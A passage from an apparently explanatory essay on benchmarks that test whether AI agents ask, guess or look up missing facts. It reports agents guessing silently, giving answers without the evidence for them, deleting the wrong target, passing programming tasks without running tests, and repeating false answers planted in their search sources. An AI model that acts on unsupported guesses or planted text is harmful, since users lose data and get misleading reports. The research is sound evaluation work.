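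*Implicit Intelligence* shows similar instability in newer models. GPT-5 met every unstated requirement in 44.9% of the scenarios, GPT-5.1 in 20.5% and GPT-5.2 in 33.7%. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met them all in 48.3%. These figures don't show how often the models fail on everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed. They also required at least one leading model to pass each scenario, so none was impossible. In runs that met some of the requirements, one common fault was that the agent acted without first looking around for relevant information.

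Looking things up also helps in *AURA* (2026), which tests questions that have an unstated purpose. For example, someone who asks where a colleague is may want to know whether the colleague is free. Literal answers covered 22% of these unstated needs, as judged by another language model. An ordinary agent that could look things up covered 73%, and adding a step that inferred the user's purpose raised this to 80%.

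The most pessimistic figures come from Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of acting step by step without seeing the whole situation. Here the assistant sees the conversation but not the task the user has in mind. After each message it can ask another question or commit to a task, and in the end it has to pick the intended task from 15 candidates.

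The researchers took tasks from benchmarks of shopping, professional work and command-line computing, and had a language model write three opening requests for each task. For a toy excavator, the vaguest request was "I need something to keep him busy", while the most concrete described a little child who loves big construction vehicles. The table shows how often, on average, 14 models picked the intended task.

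| Opening request | Shopping | Professional work | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 22.0% | 27.6% | 32.2% |
| Moderate | 24.3% | 38.7% | 41.5% |
| Concrete | 27.9% | 88.0% | 78.1% |

The paper's headline figure, that models recover the intended task 22–32% of the time (compared with 6.7% by chance), covers only the top row. The researchers checked that models could not identify the professional and command-line tasks without a conversation, so these tests exclude the obvious defaults that the defence of accuracy relies on. Because the models could ask questions for up to 15 turns, the figures measure questioning and inference together and don't show how often an assumption made without asking is right.

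The study does provide evidence against using accuracy on complete tasks to measure this ability. On the shopping tasks, all 14 models scored between 81% and 88% when they were told what the user wanted. When they had to find this out from an abstract request, their success rates ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 nano to 54% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

In a small experiment with 50 people and five products, people who acted as the assistant and started from concrete requests found the right product 48% of the time. The best model found it 37% of the time, and the median model about 25%. When Dai and colleagues gave the models transcripts of the human assistants' conversations, the median rose to 49.5%. This suggests that models can infer the answer about as well as people once somebody has asked good questions. On their own, they did worse because they lacked the information, which a model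 that answers without asking also lacks.

### Four ways to tell inference from luck

These averages don't reveal whether a particular match was luck. The evidence suggests four criteria for judging one.

1. One reading dominates, so that nearly everyone who would make the request means the same thing by it.
2. The system can find the missing fact in its surroundings, and it looks.
3. The answer changes when a relevant cue changes, and stays the same when an irrelevant one does.
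4. The likely reading in the test is also the likely one among the people who will use the system.

*The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision* (2026), which tests how models use stored information in scientific work, shows how to apply the third criterion. It pairs each situation with another that has the same request and choices but differs in one important value. The right action changes in only some pairs. A system that always takes the same action can be right in one half of a pair, but it fails any pair where the right action changes.

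When the right action is the same in both situations of a pair, a tester has to check that the answers are correct as well as consistent. In one group of pairs, the situations differed only in how much someone had already invested, which should not affect the decision. A model called Phi gave the same answer to both situations in every pair, but that answer was correct in only half of the pairs.

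The request to count the quick pit stops fails most of these criteria. In the earlier example, only 60 of 100 analysts in the first office and 20 of 100 in the second take "quick" to mean "under 24 seconds". If no file defines "quick", even a capable system that answers "six" is lucky. To apply the third criterion, a tester could add a file that sets the limit at 22 seconds, then change the limit to 24. The answer should go from two to six, and if it is six both times, the system isn't using the file.

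A request to delete "the old branch" depends more on context. A branch is a separate line of work within a software project. Suppose a project has two branches besides the main branch. Developers changed one this morning and merged the other into the main branch two years ago. An agent that checks these records and deletes the merged branch has made a sound inference. If a tester swaps the branches' histories but keeps their names the same, the agent should choose the other one. An agent that only looks for "old" in the name would fail this test.

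If the project contains three abandoned branches, the records no longer show which one is meant, and deleting the right one is luck. In UnderSpecBench, agents usually acted on a wrong target when the wording was this vague. Even when one reading is clearly the most likely, the agent may still need to ask, because the more harm a mistake would do, the more confident it must be to act without asking. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter describe a similar request, to delete old documents to free up space. They expect the agent to spare active projects and files without backups, so part of the skill is checking for a backup first.

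The defence works best for a request to make a paragraph shorter. The user hasn't given a length, but most people would accept a 120-word paragraph cut to between 60 and 80 words if it kept the meaning. A system that asked for an exact word count would be a nuisance, and the user can correct a poor guess with one more message. The system should still respond to cues, for example by making the paragraph much shorter if the user adds that it has to fit in a text message.

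Although the system shows real skill in this example, its accuracy mark would still depend mostly on luck. A program that compared the result with a single stored paragraph would fail almost every good edit. If the benchmark's author had set an unstated limit of 65 words, a 62-word version would pass and a 70-word version would fail, although most users would be happy with either.

The criteria can also disagree, because the third concerns how the system reached its answer and the first and fourth concern whether its assumption will stay correct in use. In an office where 99 analysts in 100 mean "under 24 seconds", a system that always assumes 24 serves almost everyone well. It fails the third criterion because it responds to no cue, yet it is reliable in the engineers' sense as long as it stays in that office.

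Judging the first and fourth requires evidence about users, which benchmark authors may not have. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two independent experts review each scenario for expectations that only its author might hold. They acknowledge that their scenarios may still not represent what people of other cultures, ages or technical backgrounds expect.

### Strict and graded support

These disagreements stem from the question of how much evidence an answer needs. *Why Didn't It Check?* uses a strict standard, under which an answer is supported only if it is correct for every possible value of the missing fact. Its prompts define a missing entry as "unknown" and offer a tool that would reveal the value. In one experiment, the model Qwen3-32B answered correctly in 54 of the 64 cases where it needed that value (84%), but only 43 answers (67% of cases) were supported, and the other 11 correct answers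 were lucky.

A graded standard accepts an answer if the alternatives are improbable enough. Let P(a) be the probability that *a* is the intended answer, given everything the system has seen. Then

strict support: P(a) = 1

graded support: P(a) ≥ t, for some threshold t below 1

In the first office, P(six) is 0.6, so the answer "six" fails the strict standard and any graded standard with a threshold above 0.6. If 97 analysts in 100 meant "under 24 seconds", "six" would pass a graded standard with a threshold of 0.95 but still fail the strict one.

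A tester can apply the strict standard without knowing how common each reading is. But it rules out many assumptions that users would want a system to make. The graded standard is closer to how people talk to each other, but someone has to choose the threshold and estimate the probabilities.

A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for those probabilities, because it can come from a strong habit as easily as from good evidence. Dai and colleagues call a correct choice "lucky" if the model was relatively uncertain when it made it. On the vaguest command-line requests, GPT-5.4 was confidently right in 9.4% of conversations and lucky in 15.3%. It was confidently wrong in 30.6%, about three times as often as it was confidently right.

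The choice of standard can make a large difference to a score. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a test of agents that use websites, the best agent appeared to succeed on 83.2% of tasks, but the figure falls to 48.6% when counting only successes in which the agent had seen evidence for its answer. In one apparent success without such evidence, it recommended a Google data analytics course as suitable for beginners without opening the course's page. The recommendation may well have been right, and a graded standard might accept it, but the agent had not checked whether the course had changed.

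In practice, the strict standard also depends on judgements of probability, because a tester who leaves a value out of the legal range has in effect decided that it is too unlikely to matter.

For many requests, a system can satisfy both standards by stating its assumption. "Six, counting stops under 24 seconds" is true whatever the analyst meant, and an analyst who meant 22 can see what to correct. A grading program that extracts only the number would score this reply the same as "six" alone. Stating the assumption helps less in the case of the old branch if the agent does so only after deleting the wrong branch.

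## Scoring the choice to answer, ask or stop

A benchmark can give "Six, counting stops under 24 seconds" more credit than "six" only if it scores how the system handled the missing limit as well as the number it gave. The benchmark's author has to decide which kinds of response are acceptable for each item.

| Response | Pit-stop example | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "Six" | The available information settles the answer, or makes one reading so likely that a question would cost more than it saves |
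| Answer with a stated assumption | "Six, counting stops under 24 seconds" | The user can see the assumption, and a wrong one is cheap to correct |
| Give several readings | "Two under 22 seconds, four under 23, six under 24" | There are only a few readings, and each takes little work |
| Ask | "How many seconds count as quick?" | The user knows the missing fact, and a mistake would cost more than the interruption |
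| Decline | "I can't tell which stops count as quick" | Nobody available can supply the fact, and a guess would be risky |

Agents also stop in ways that the table doesn't include. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, a language model sorted the runs in which the agent took no action into questions, refusals and deferrals. A deferral ends with an analysis or a dry run and no clear question. Refusals made up at most 2.5% of any agent's runs, while deferrals reached 25.7% for one agent. After a deferral, the user usually has neither the finished work nor a question to answer, although a dry run that names the branch the agent would delete comes close to stating an assumption.

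### Three versions of a task

A score for asking means little unless the benchmark also includes prompts where asking is a mistake. A matched design therefore uses three kinds of prompt.

| Version | Prompt | Right response | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | Count the quick pit stops | Ask, state an assumption or give several readings | Guessing silently |
| Completed | Count the quick pit stops, meaning those under 24 seconds | "Six" | Counting wrongly, or asking for a fact the prompt contains |
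| Clear control | Count all the pit stops | "Ten" | Asking out of habit |

The completed version shows whether a system that failed the underspecified version lacked information or skill. It can't fully replace the clear control, because completed prompts are unusually explicit. A system might answer them directly and still ask unnecessary questions when people write ordinary, shorter requests.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, used all three kinds. They sampled 1,000 questions, 425 clear and 575 ambiguous, from an existing collection called AmbigQA. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 film versions. AmbigQA also contains specific rewrites of the ambiguous questions, and this sample had 2,460 of them.

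A training experiment shows why the control matters. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, removed facts from 400 questions in mathematics, medicine, science and logic to make part of the AskBench benchmark. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to ask for missing facts. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 33.2% to 61.5%, and the share on which it obtained every missing fact before answering rose from 21.4% to 67.9%.

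On a separate set of tasks, the trained model asked questions about 94% of the vague ones, up from 65% before training. But it answered only 63% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. A second version, trained to correct users' false claims, asked about every vague task and answered only half of the clear ones directly. A test with only vague tasks would have shown the improvement and missed the drop in direct answers. The percentages are consistent with a sample of just 17 vague tasks and eight clear ones, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

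AskBench also gives a rough count of unsupported answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 56.7% of the 400 questions right, although it obtained all the missing facts in only 12.4% of cases. It must have answered at least 44% of the questions correctly while still missing at least one of the removed facts. Some of those facts probably didn't matter, some questions were multiple choice, and the model may have seen other questions in training.

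### Why counting questions is not enough

The simplest measure of asking is the share of underspecified items on which a system asks a question. A system that responds to every prompt with a question would score 100%.

A count of requests for help can mislead even when every task requires help. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models images that lacked information needed to answer, such as one of an object hidden behind blocks. The models could name the object, say they didn't know, or choose a request such as moving the blocks. To test whether the models understood the requests, the researchers replaced the useful ones with nonsensical ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch. One model chose the useful requests 37% of the time and the nonsensical ones 49% of the time, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI models would rather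 guess than ask for help, researchers find*. This showed that the model was willing to pick any option and didn't understand what was missing.

The quality of a system's questions is an equally poor measure by itself. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested eleven models on DiscoBench, a set of 211 web-research tasks with one to three ambiguous steps each. Of the questions Qwen3.6-Max asked, 94.7% were sound, the highest rate of any model. But it asked only 0.07 questions per task and had the lowest accuracy, 12.3%.

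Trinh and colleagues combine both sides in a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, but its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average of the two would give 44%, which is far too high for an agent that asked 46 useless questions. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%, and one that asked nothing would score zero.

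The results for HiL-Bench's database tasks show why it helps to report the two parts separately.

| Model | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |

Opus and GPT-5.4 asked equally relevant questions, but GPT-5.4 missed most of the gaps. Gemini found almost as many gaps as Opus but used about two more questions per task.

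Ranking the four models by Ask-F1 gives the same order as ranking them by tasks solved on these tasks, but not on the programming tasks. Opus had the lowest Ask-F1 on the programming tasks, 29.9%, but still solved the most. All four models solved so few of them that this may be partly chance, but it suggests that Ask-F1 should accompany a measure of success rather than replace it.

The formula has other weaknesses. Repeated questions about the same gap all count as relevant, so an agent can raise its precision by asking a good question twice. Recall is undefined for a task without gaps, and every task in HiL-Bench has at least three, so the benchmark has no fully specified tasks to serve as a control. Ask-F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, but someone whose live database is at risk would rather answer several pointless questions than risk one silent mistake.

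### Training on the score

Trinh and colleagues also used the idea behind Ask-F1 to train the openly available model Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it earned up to one more point, equal to the share of gaps it had asked about.

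Under this scheme, the agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions gets 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8 = −2.6 points. With five questions it would get 1.9, and with none it would get zero. Ignoring the final bonus, a question is worth asking if the probability p that it concerns a real gap is above 0.25, because 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) is then positive.

They trained the model on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 others. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all rose. Training on database tasks also improved Ask-F1 on programming tasks, and training on programming tasks improved it on database tasks, though both gains were smaller than those from training on the same kind of task. The model wasn't rewarded for solving the task, so the rise in solved tasks is good evidence that missing information had caused some of its failures. But with 30 test tasks, a single task changes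 the share solved by more than three percentage points, and the same simulated colleague judged the questions in training and in testing. All the tasks lacked needed information, so the experiment also couldn't show whether the model had begun to ask needless questions about complete instructions.

The AskBench results suggest that the model might have learned to ask questions even when none are needed. Zhao and colleagues deducted two points whenever their model gave a final answer before the last turn of a conversation, and every training conversation had something missing or wrong in it. This training gives a model little incentive to answer complete prompts without asking a question first.

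ProactiveBench provides the most extreme case. De Min and colleagues trained two small models with a higher reward for a right answer than for a request for help, and the models reached 37.4% and 38.6% accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the 22 models without this training, reached 34.0%. When the two rewards were equal, The Decoder reports, accuracy fell to 5.4% because the model kept asking for help.

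If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and a request *a*, asking has the higher expected score whenever the model's chance of being right is below *a*. With *a* = 1, the model should never answer unless it is certain. ProactiveBench allows a limited number of requests and then marks the item wrong, so a model that only asks fails almost everything. Ordinary accuracy marking sets *a* to zero, which favors guessing over asking even when the model is unlikely to be right.

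### When systems ask

A model that doesn't ask for clarification may still have noticed that a question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie tested ten models on the same questions in two ways. When they asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they asked for answers instead, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate and clarifying questions even less common.

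The gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Many of the models also flagged a large share of the clear questions, so some of their apparent recognition was a general tendency to call questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, judging roughly 90% of the clear questions correctly but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. The second prompt also asked for an answer, which discourages models from asking questions. The models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by late-2026 standards.

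DiscoBench found a similar gap in newer models. Warning them that a request might be ambiguous raised their average F1 score for detecting ambiguity from 45.3% to 64.9%, but raised their accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Removing the ambiguity from the tasks raised accuracy by 27 to 40 points, depending on the model, so the warning produced only a small part of the possible improvement.

The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching, they fail at asking* reports that, at ambiguous steps, agents succeeded 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed at once, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. Agents probably search longest on the hardest steps, so the lower figure for repeated searching doesn't show that searching does harm. Immediate guesses can often match the reference answer, but if success at each step were independent,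 they would get three ambiguous steps right only 18% of the time, compared with 81% for searching and asking.

How often a model asks a question depends on both the model and the software that runs it, called the harness. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's Codex harness and in 10.5% under OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a dry run. The researchers suspect that the Codex harness makes asking an obvious option by giving the model a dedicated tool for it, but they did not test this by adding such a tool to OpenCode. Models also differed under the same harness. With OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek V4 in 1.7%.

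Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions under Codex than under the other harness, but it took harmful actions about equally often under both, and its rate of safe success was ten points lower under Codex. It seems to have asked the extra questions mainly where it would otherwise have stopped or succeeded, which comparing only how often it asked would not show.

Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but descriptions of greater potential damage made little difference, even though a cautious user would want more questions when more damage is possible. As the intended action became vaguer, the share of runs in which Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question under the Claude Code harness rose to 63.1%, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level. The researchers' explanation is that a missing target makes it obvious what to ask, such as which of three branches to delete, whereas a vague purpose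 or a dangerous setting doesn't.

This may help explain why one estimate from AM-Bench differs greatly between kinds of missing information. For that estimate, when a model asked a question, Huang and colleagues credited it with the result from the complete version of the task.

| What the prompt lacked | Success observed | Success if questions had replies | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% | 24.1 |
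| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% | 6.6 |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% | 9.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% | 6.6 |
| Limits missing | 0.0% | 3.2% | 3.2 |
| Limits ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% | 3.1 |

Replies to the agents' questions would have let them finish much of the incomplete work but would have prevented few violations of the limits. The agents rarely asked questions when limits were missing, so the small effect doesn't show that information about limits is less useful. The average success rate was 76.5% with complete instructions, and replies raised it from zero to only 3.2% when limits were missing, which implies that agents asked a question in only about 4% of those runs. An agent can detect that it has no goal because it gets stuck, but it gets no similar sign that a restriction is missing.

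The estimates are generous because they are calculated as if any question would recover everything the prompt left out. For example, an agent that asked only about a file format would be counted as also learning which profiles it must not open.

### What a question is worth

*LHAW* measures efficiency by dividing the improvement in a model's score by the number of questions it asked. On the 100 edited tasks from MCP-Atlas, access to a simulated user raised the pass@3 scores of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 by 32 points. Sonnet gained 0.17 points per question, or one more solved task for about every six questions, while GPT-5.2 gained 0.07, or one more for about every 14. These figures count the questions from all three attempts at each task.

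A model that rarely asks can have a high gain per question even if its questions add little to its overall score. On TheAgentCompany's tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model on any of the three benchmarks, 0.24, but its score rose by only 4.8 points, or about four of 85 tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2's gain per question was only 0.08, but its questions raised its score by 22 points, to 91%. A user who cares about finished work would prefer the larger increase, even though it took many questions.

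The researchers also tested whether a model would adjust to the user's situation. They told Sonnet that the user was a supervisor waiting to answer questions, someone available but with other work to do, or a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The gains below are increases in the average share of checks passed, over 300 attempts.

| Description of the user | Questions | Gain in points | Gain per question |
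|---|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 25.6 | 0.09 |
| Available, with other work | 241 | 23.8 | 0.10 |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

The average does not show how quickly the value of further questions falls. Sonnet asked 62 more questions with no description than with the busy executive, and each added about 0.11 points. It asked 80 more with the supervisor than with no description, and each added only about 0.03. Whether the extra questions were worth asking depends on the value of the user's time, which the benchmark does not estimate.

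Sonnet was also selective about when to ask. It asked almost one question per attempt when the missing information was critical and the supervisor was waiting, but only 0.22 when the omission was harmless and the user was the executive. But the prompts had more or less told it what to do. The supervisor's version included the words "Do not guess." The test therefore shows that Sonnet can follow a policy on interruptions, but is weaker evidence of whether it could work one out from ordinary signs that someone is busy.

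A system that can ask only a few questions has to choose when to ask them. *LHAW* cites *Clarify When Necessary*, a 2025 paper by Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi, which found that a better estimate of uncertainty doubled the benefit of asking about just 10% of cases.

Another way to measure the burden on users is to count the turns an agent takes to settle what is missing. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) gives a programming agent a credit of 1/log₂(turn + 1) for each missing requirement it settles, which is 1 in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Requirements it never settles score 0. If two requirements are missing, an agent that settles both in the first turn scores 1, while one that settles the first in the first turn and the second in the third turn scores 0.75.

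This score distinguishes between agents with similar recall. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder both settled about 64% of the missing requirements, but Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4 turns on average and Qwen3-Coder took 1.6, so their approximate scores were 0.37 and 0.46. The average number of turns would be misleading on its own, because CodeLlama-70B also took 1.6 turns but settled only 38.5% of the requirements.

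Benchmarks differ on whether to reward a message that asks several questions at once. Li and colleagues favour such messages in ClarEval because they save turns. HiL-Bench gives each one credit for at most one piece of missing information, and in *LHAW* the model that reviewed the questions counted compound ones as a fault. An agent that sends the user a single list of four questions could therefore score well on ClarEval and badly on HiL-Bench without any change in how useful it is.

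### Simulated users, interruptions and consequences

All these experiments replace the user with a program, which makes the replies cheap and repeatable. HiL-Bench's simulated colleague recognised 91% of the questions that people had labelled as relevant, so it would turn away about one good question in eleven. ClarEval uses fixed scripts that link each topic to a prepared answer. In AskBench, the same language model plays the user and marks the answers, and it also supplied the rewards in training, so part of the trained model's improvement may come from learning what that judge accepts.

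Simulated users are also better informed and more patient than real ones. They know the hidden value, reply at once, and don't give worse answers after repeated questions. A real analyst may have no limit in mind for "quick" and may want the system to suggest one. A benchmark could test this by including some simulated users who reply that they don't know. The system should then state an assumption or give several readings, and it would lose marks if it kept asking.

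According to *LHAW*, questions break the user's concentration, delay the work and, when there are too many, reduce trust. Frequent requests can also make the replies less careful. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* cites an Anthropic report that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, but someone who approves nearly everything could easily approve one that names the wrong database.

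A score can deduct a small amount for each question and a larger amount for each wrong answer. In an invented example, three systems face 80 clear prompts and 20 underspecified ones. They solve every task once they have the facts, and when they guess at missing facts, their answers match the reference 60% of the time. One never asks, one always asks, and a selective one asks about 15 of the underspecified prompts and four of the clear ones. In the last three columns, a system loses 0.1 marks for each question, which always gets a correct reply, and earns one mark for each right answer.

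| System | Accuracy if nobody replies | Wrong answers lose 0 | Wrong answers lose 1 | Wrong answers lose 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 92% | 92 | 84 | 20 |
| Selective | 79% | 96.1 | 94.1 | 78.1 |
| Always asks | 0% | 90 | 90 | 90 |

When questions get no replies, the system that never asks has the highest plain accuracy. When questions do get replies, the selective system leads as long as a wrong answer loses less than about three marks. Above that, the system that always asks does best, because the selective one still makes two silent mistakes. Always asking may therefore be right for tasks where a mistake does serious harm, such as deleting databases, even though it would be tiresome for tasks like counting pit stops.

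A realistic benchmark would contain both kinds of task, so it would need a separate loss for each task. Setting those losses takes judgement, but leaving them out is also a judgement, because it treats a wrong count and a deleted database as equally bad. Equal losses would also hide the weakness that *Coding Agents Are Guessing* found, because an agent would not be penalised for failing to ask more often when the potential damage is greater.

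## The case for recording how an answer was reached

Two systems that both answer "six" without asking a question get the same score for asking, even if one found a file that defines a quick stop as one under 24 seconds and the other assumed that limit. To tell them apart, a tester has to know what each had seen before it answered. The second remedy is therefore to keep the trajectory, the recorded sequence of a system's steps, and to judge separately whether an answer had support and whether it was right.

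### One prompt, two hidden values

Justin Bronder, an independent researcher, built a small, clean test of this kind for *Why Didn't It Check?*. Its tasks are tables with one missing entry. In one, a candidate qualifies only if all three fields are "yes". Lucas has three yeses. Emma has two, and the table marks her third field as not supplied. The model has to name the only candidate who qualifies or reply that the table doesn't establish one.

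If Emma's missing value is "no", the right answer is Lucas. If it is "yes", two candidates qualify, and the right answer is that no single candidate is established. The prompt is identical in both cases, so a model that names Lucas without looking up Emma's value is right in the first case and wrong in the second. There is little reason to skip the lookup, because the prompt states that a missing value means unknown, not false, gives the value's location, and allows one lookup.

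A program then varies the missing value, as in the test for underspecified instructions. If the right answer changes and the model named a candidate without looking up the value, the program marks the answer as unsupported. This check doesn't use the hidden value, so it can catch an unsupported answer that happens to be right.

Qwen3-32B needed the missing value in all 64 cases mentioned earlier. It looked the value up in 41 of them, and in two more it answered that the table did not establish anyone as the answer. In the other 21, it named a candidate without support.

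| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 43 | 0 |
| Unsupported | 11 | 10 |

About half of the unsupported answers were right, as expected when each prompt has one hidden value that makes the answer right and another that makes it wrong.

Whenever the program found an unsupported answer, it looked up the missing value and had the model answer again. After 21 extra lookups, all 64 answers were correct and supported. The number of correct answers rose by ten and the number of supported answers by 21. A rule that triggered lookups only for wrong answers would have required the answer key, and it would have left the 11 answers that were correct by luck unsupported.

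The second chance to answer, rather than the evidence, might have caused the improvement. Bronder tested this in a larger experiment with 256 prompts, in which 33 of the 512 first responses (6.4%) were unsupported. He restored each of those 33 conversations to the point just after the unsupported answer and continued it three times from the same random seed, each time with a different lookup result. The three results had the same format and length and differed in a single character.

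| Lookup result | What the model did with its answer |
|---|---|
| The missing value rules the answer out | Withdrew it in 33 of 33 cases |
| The missing value supports the answer | Kept it in 33 of 33 |
| No value returned | Kept it in 33 of 33 |

An extra turn without new information changed nothing, so the evidence must have caused the corrections. The meanings of the characters also rotated between prompts, so the model cannot have been simply withdrawing its answer whenever it saw a particular letter.

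The experiments cover two artificial kinds of task, and their results are weak evidence of how often models give unsupported answers in ordinary work. Qwen3-32B gave unsupported answers in a third of the cases in one experiment and 6% in another. In the larger experiment, 31 prompts led to an unsupported answer, 29 of them on only one of two attempts. Google's Gemma 4 looked up the value in all 512 of its first responses, so it had no unsupported answers to correct. But it used a different prompt format, and Bronder ran it with settings chosen to match Qwen's instead of the ones Google recommends. In every correction, the model withdrew a claim. Bronder did not test whether evidence would lead a model to make a claim it had wrongly held back.

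### Answers that the system was not meant to find

Bronder's test catches systems that answer with too little information. An agent can also get credit because it found more information than the benchmark's author intended, such as a web page that contains the answer. GPT-5.2 passed the "edit_only" task for a similar reason, although its extra information probably came from training.

Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, measure how much difference it makes when an agent finds an answer stated in a source. Their test, AcquaBench, runs an agent on the same question under three conditions. In the first, the agent can search only the sources that the benchmark intends. In the second, one source has an added sentence that gives the correct answer. In the third, the added sentence gives a wrong answer of the same type and roughly the same length.

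One question was who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. The agent got it wrong when no sentence was planted, answered Alain Robbe-Grillet when the correct sentence was planted, and repeated the false name when the false sentence was planted. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over 540 runs per condition, from 135 questions that each model attempted through four search interfaces.

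| Model | Nothing planted | Correct answer planted | Wrong answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 70.9 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0 | 83.9 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0 | 83.3 | 64.3 |

The last two columns differ only in the planted value, so the gap of 19 to 26 points between them shows that the agents' success depended on that value. The first two columns can't show this on their own, because any extra sentence on the subject might help an agent. The gap combines a gain of 11 to 18 points from a correct value with a loss of 7 or 8 from a wrong one, both measured against the first column.

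Planted answers also obscured a difference between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points when nothing was planted. When the correct answer was planted, it trailed by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

Luo and Peng then tried to detect the plants from the trajectories by checking whether any single source the agent opened contained most of the words in both the question and the agent's answer. This worked well when one sentence gave the answer away, but not when they split the information so that one source linked the question to a code and another linked the code to the answer. The agents still used the split plant, since they scored 12 to 15 points higher with a correct one than with a wrong one. A record therefore has to include everything the agent opened, because an answer can come from several sources that each look harmless alone.

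The models are small and date from 2024, and the design requires questions whose answers fit in a planted sentence. The results don't show how often agents come across leaked answers in real use. But the same comparison would work for missing information, with the definition of "quick" as the planted value.

### Passing by a disorderly route

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10.7% of successful programming runs were "Lucky Passes", meaning that the agent succeeded through a disorderly process. Typically, the agent repeated nearly the same failed edit until one version worked, or submitted its code without running a test. A Lucky Pass is therefore different from a lucky match, which involves guessing at missing information.

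The researchers needed a standard for judging an agent's process, and a single reference solution would have been unfair to agents that worked differently. They started with 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A program labels each step as exploring, editing, verifying or bookkeeping. The label depends on what came before, so reading a file counts as exploring at the start and as verifying once the agent has edited that file.

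For each task, the program then merges five successful runs into one branching map. Runs that begin with equivalent actions share a path, which splits where their actions differ. Each route through the map is one way to solve the task. The map used to examine a run never includes that run. Of the 60 tasks, 47 had enough successful runs, which left 1,815 runs, 1,136 of them successful.

A run's score out of 100 depends on how much of the map it covers, how closely its order of work resembles that of the successful runs, and whether it moves from exploring to editing to testing without looping back. Passing the tests adds ten points. A successful run that scores below 47 is called "lucky", and one that scores 70 or above is called "ideal". There were 122 lucky runs, 229 ideal ones and 785 in between.

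| Model | Rank by runs passed | Rank by process score | Runs passed | Process score of passing runs | "Lucky" share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 87.9% | 66.2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 86.8% | 67.4 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6 | 77.3% | 56.7 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4 | 7 | 64.6% | 56.1 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 8 | 59.9% | 54.7 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 5 | 45.9% | 58.3 | 15.3% |
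| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 4 | 42.9% | 59.2 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 3 | 34.9% | 63.4 | 4.1% |

GPT-4o moves from last to third when the eight models are ranked by process score. It passed only about a third of its runs, so it might have looked orderly because it succeeded mainly on easy tasks. But the ranking stayed the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved. Someone who needs finished work would still prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which passed more than twice as often.

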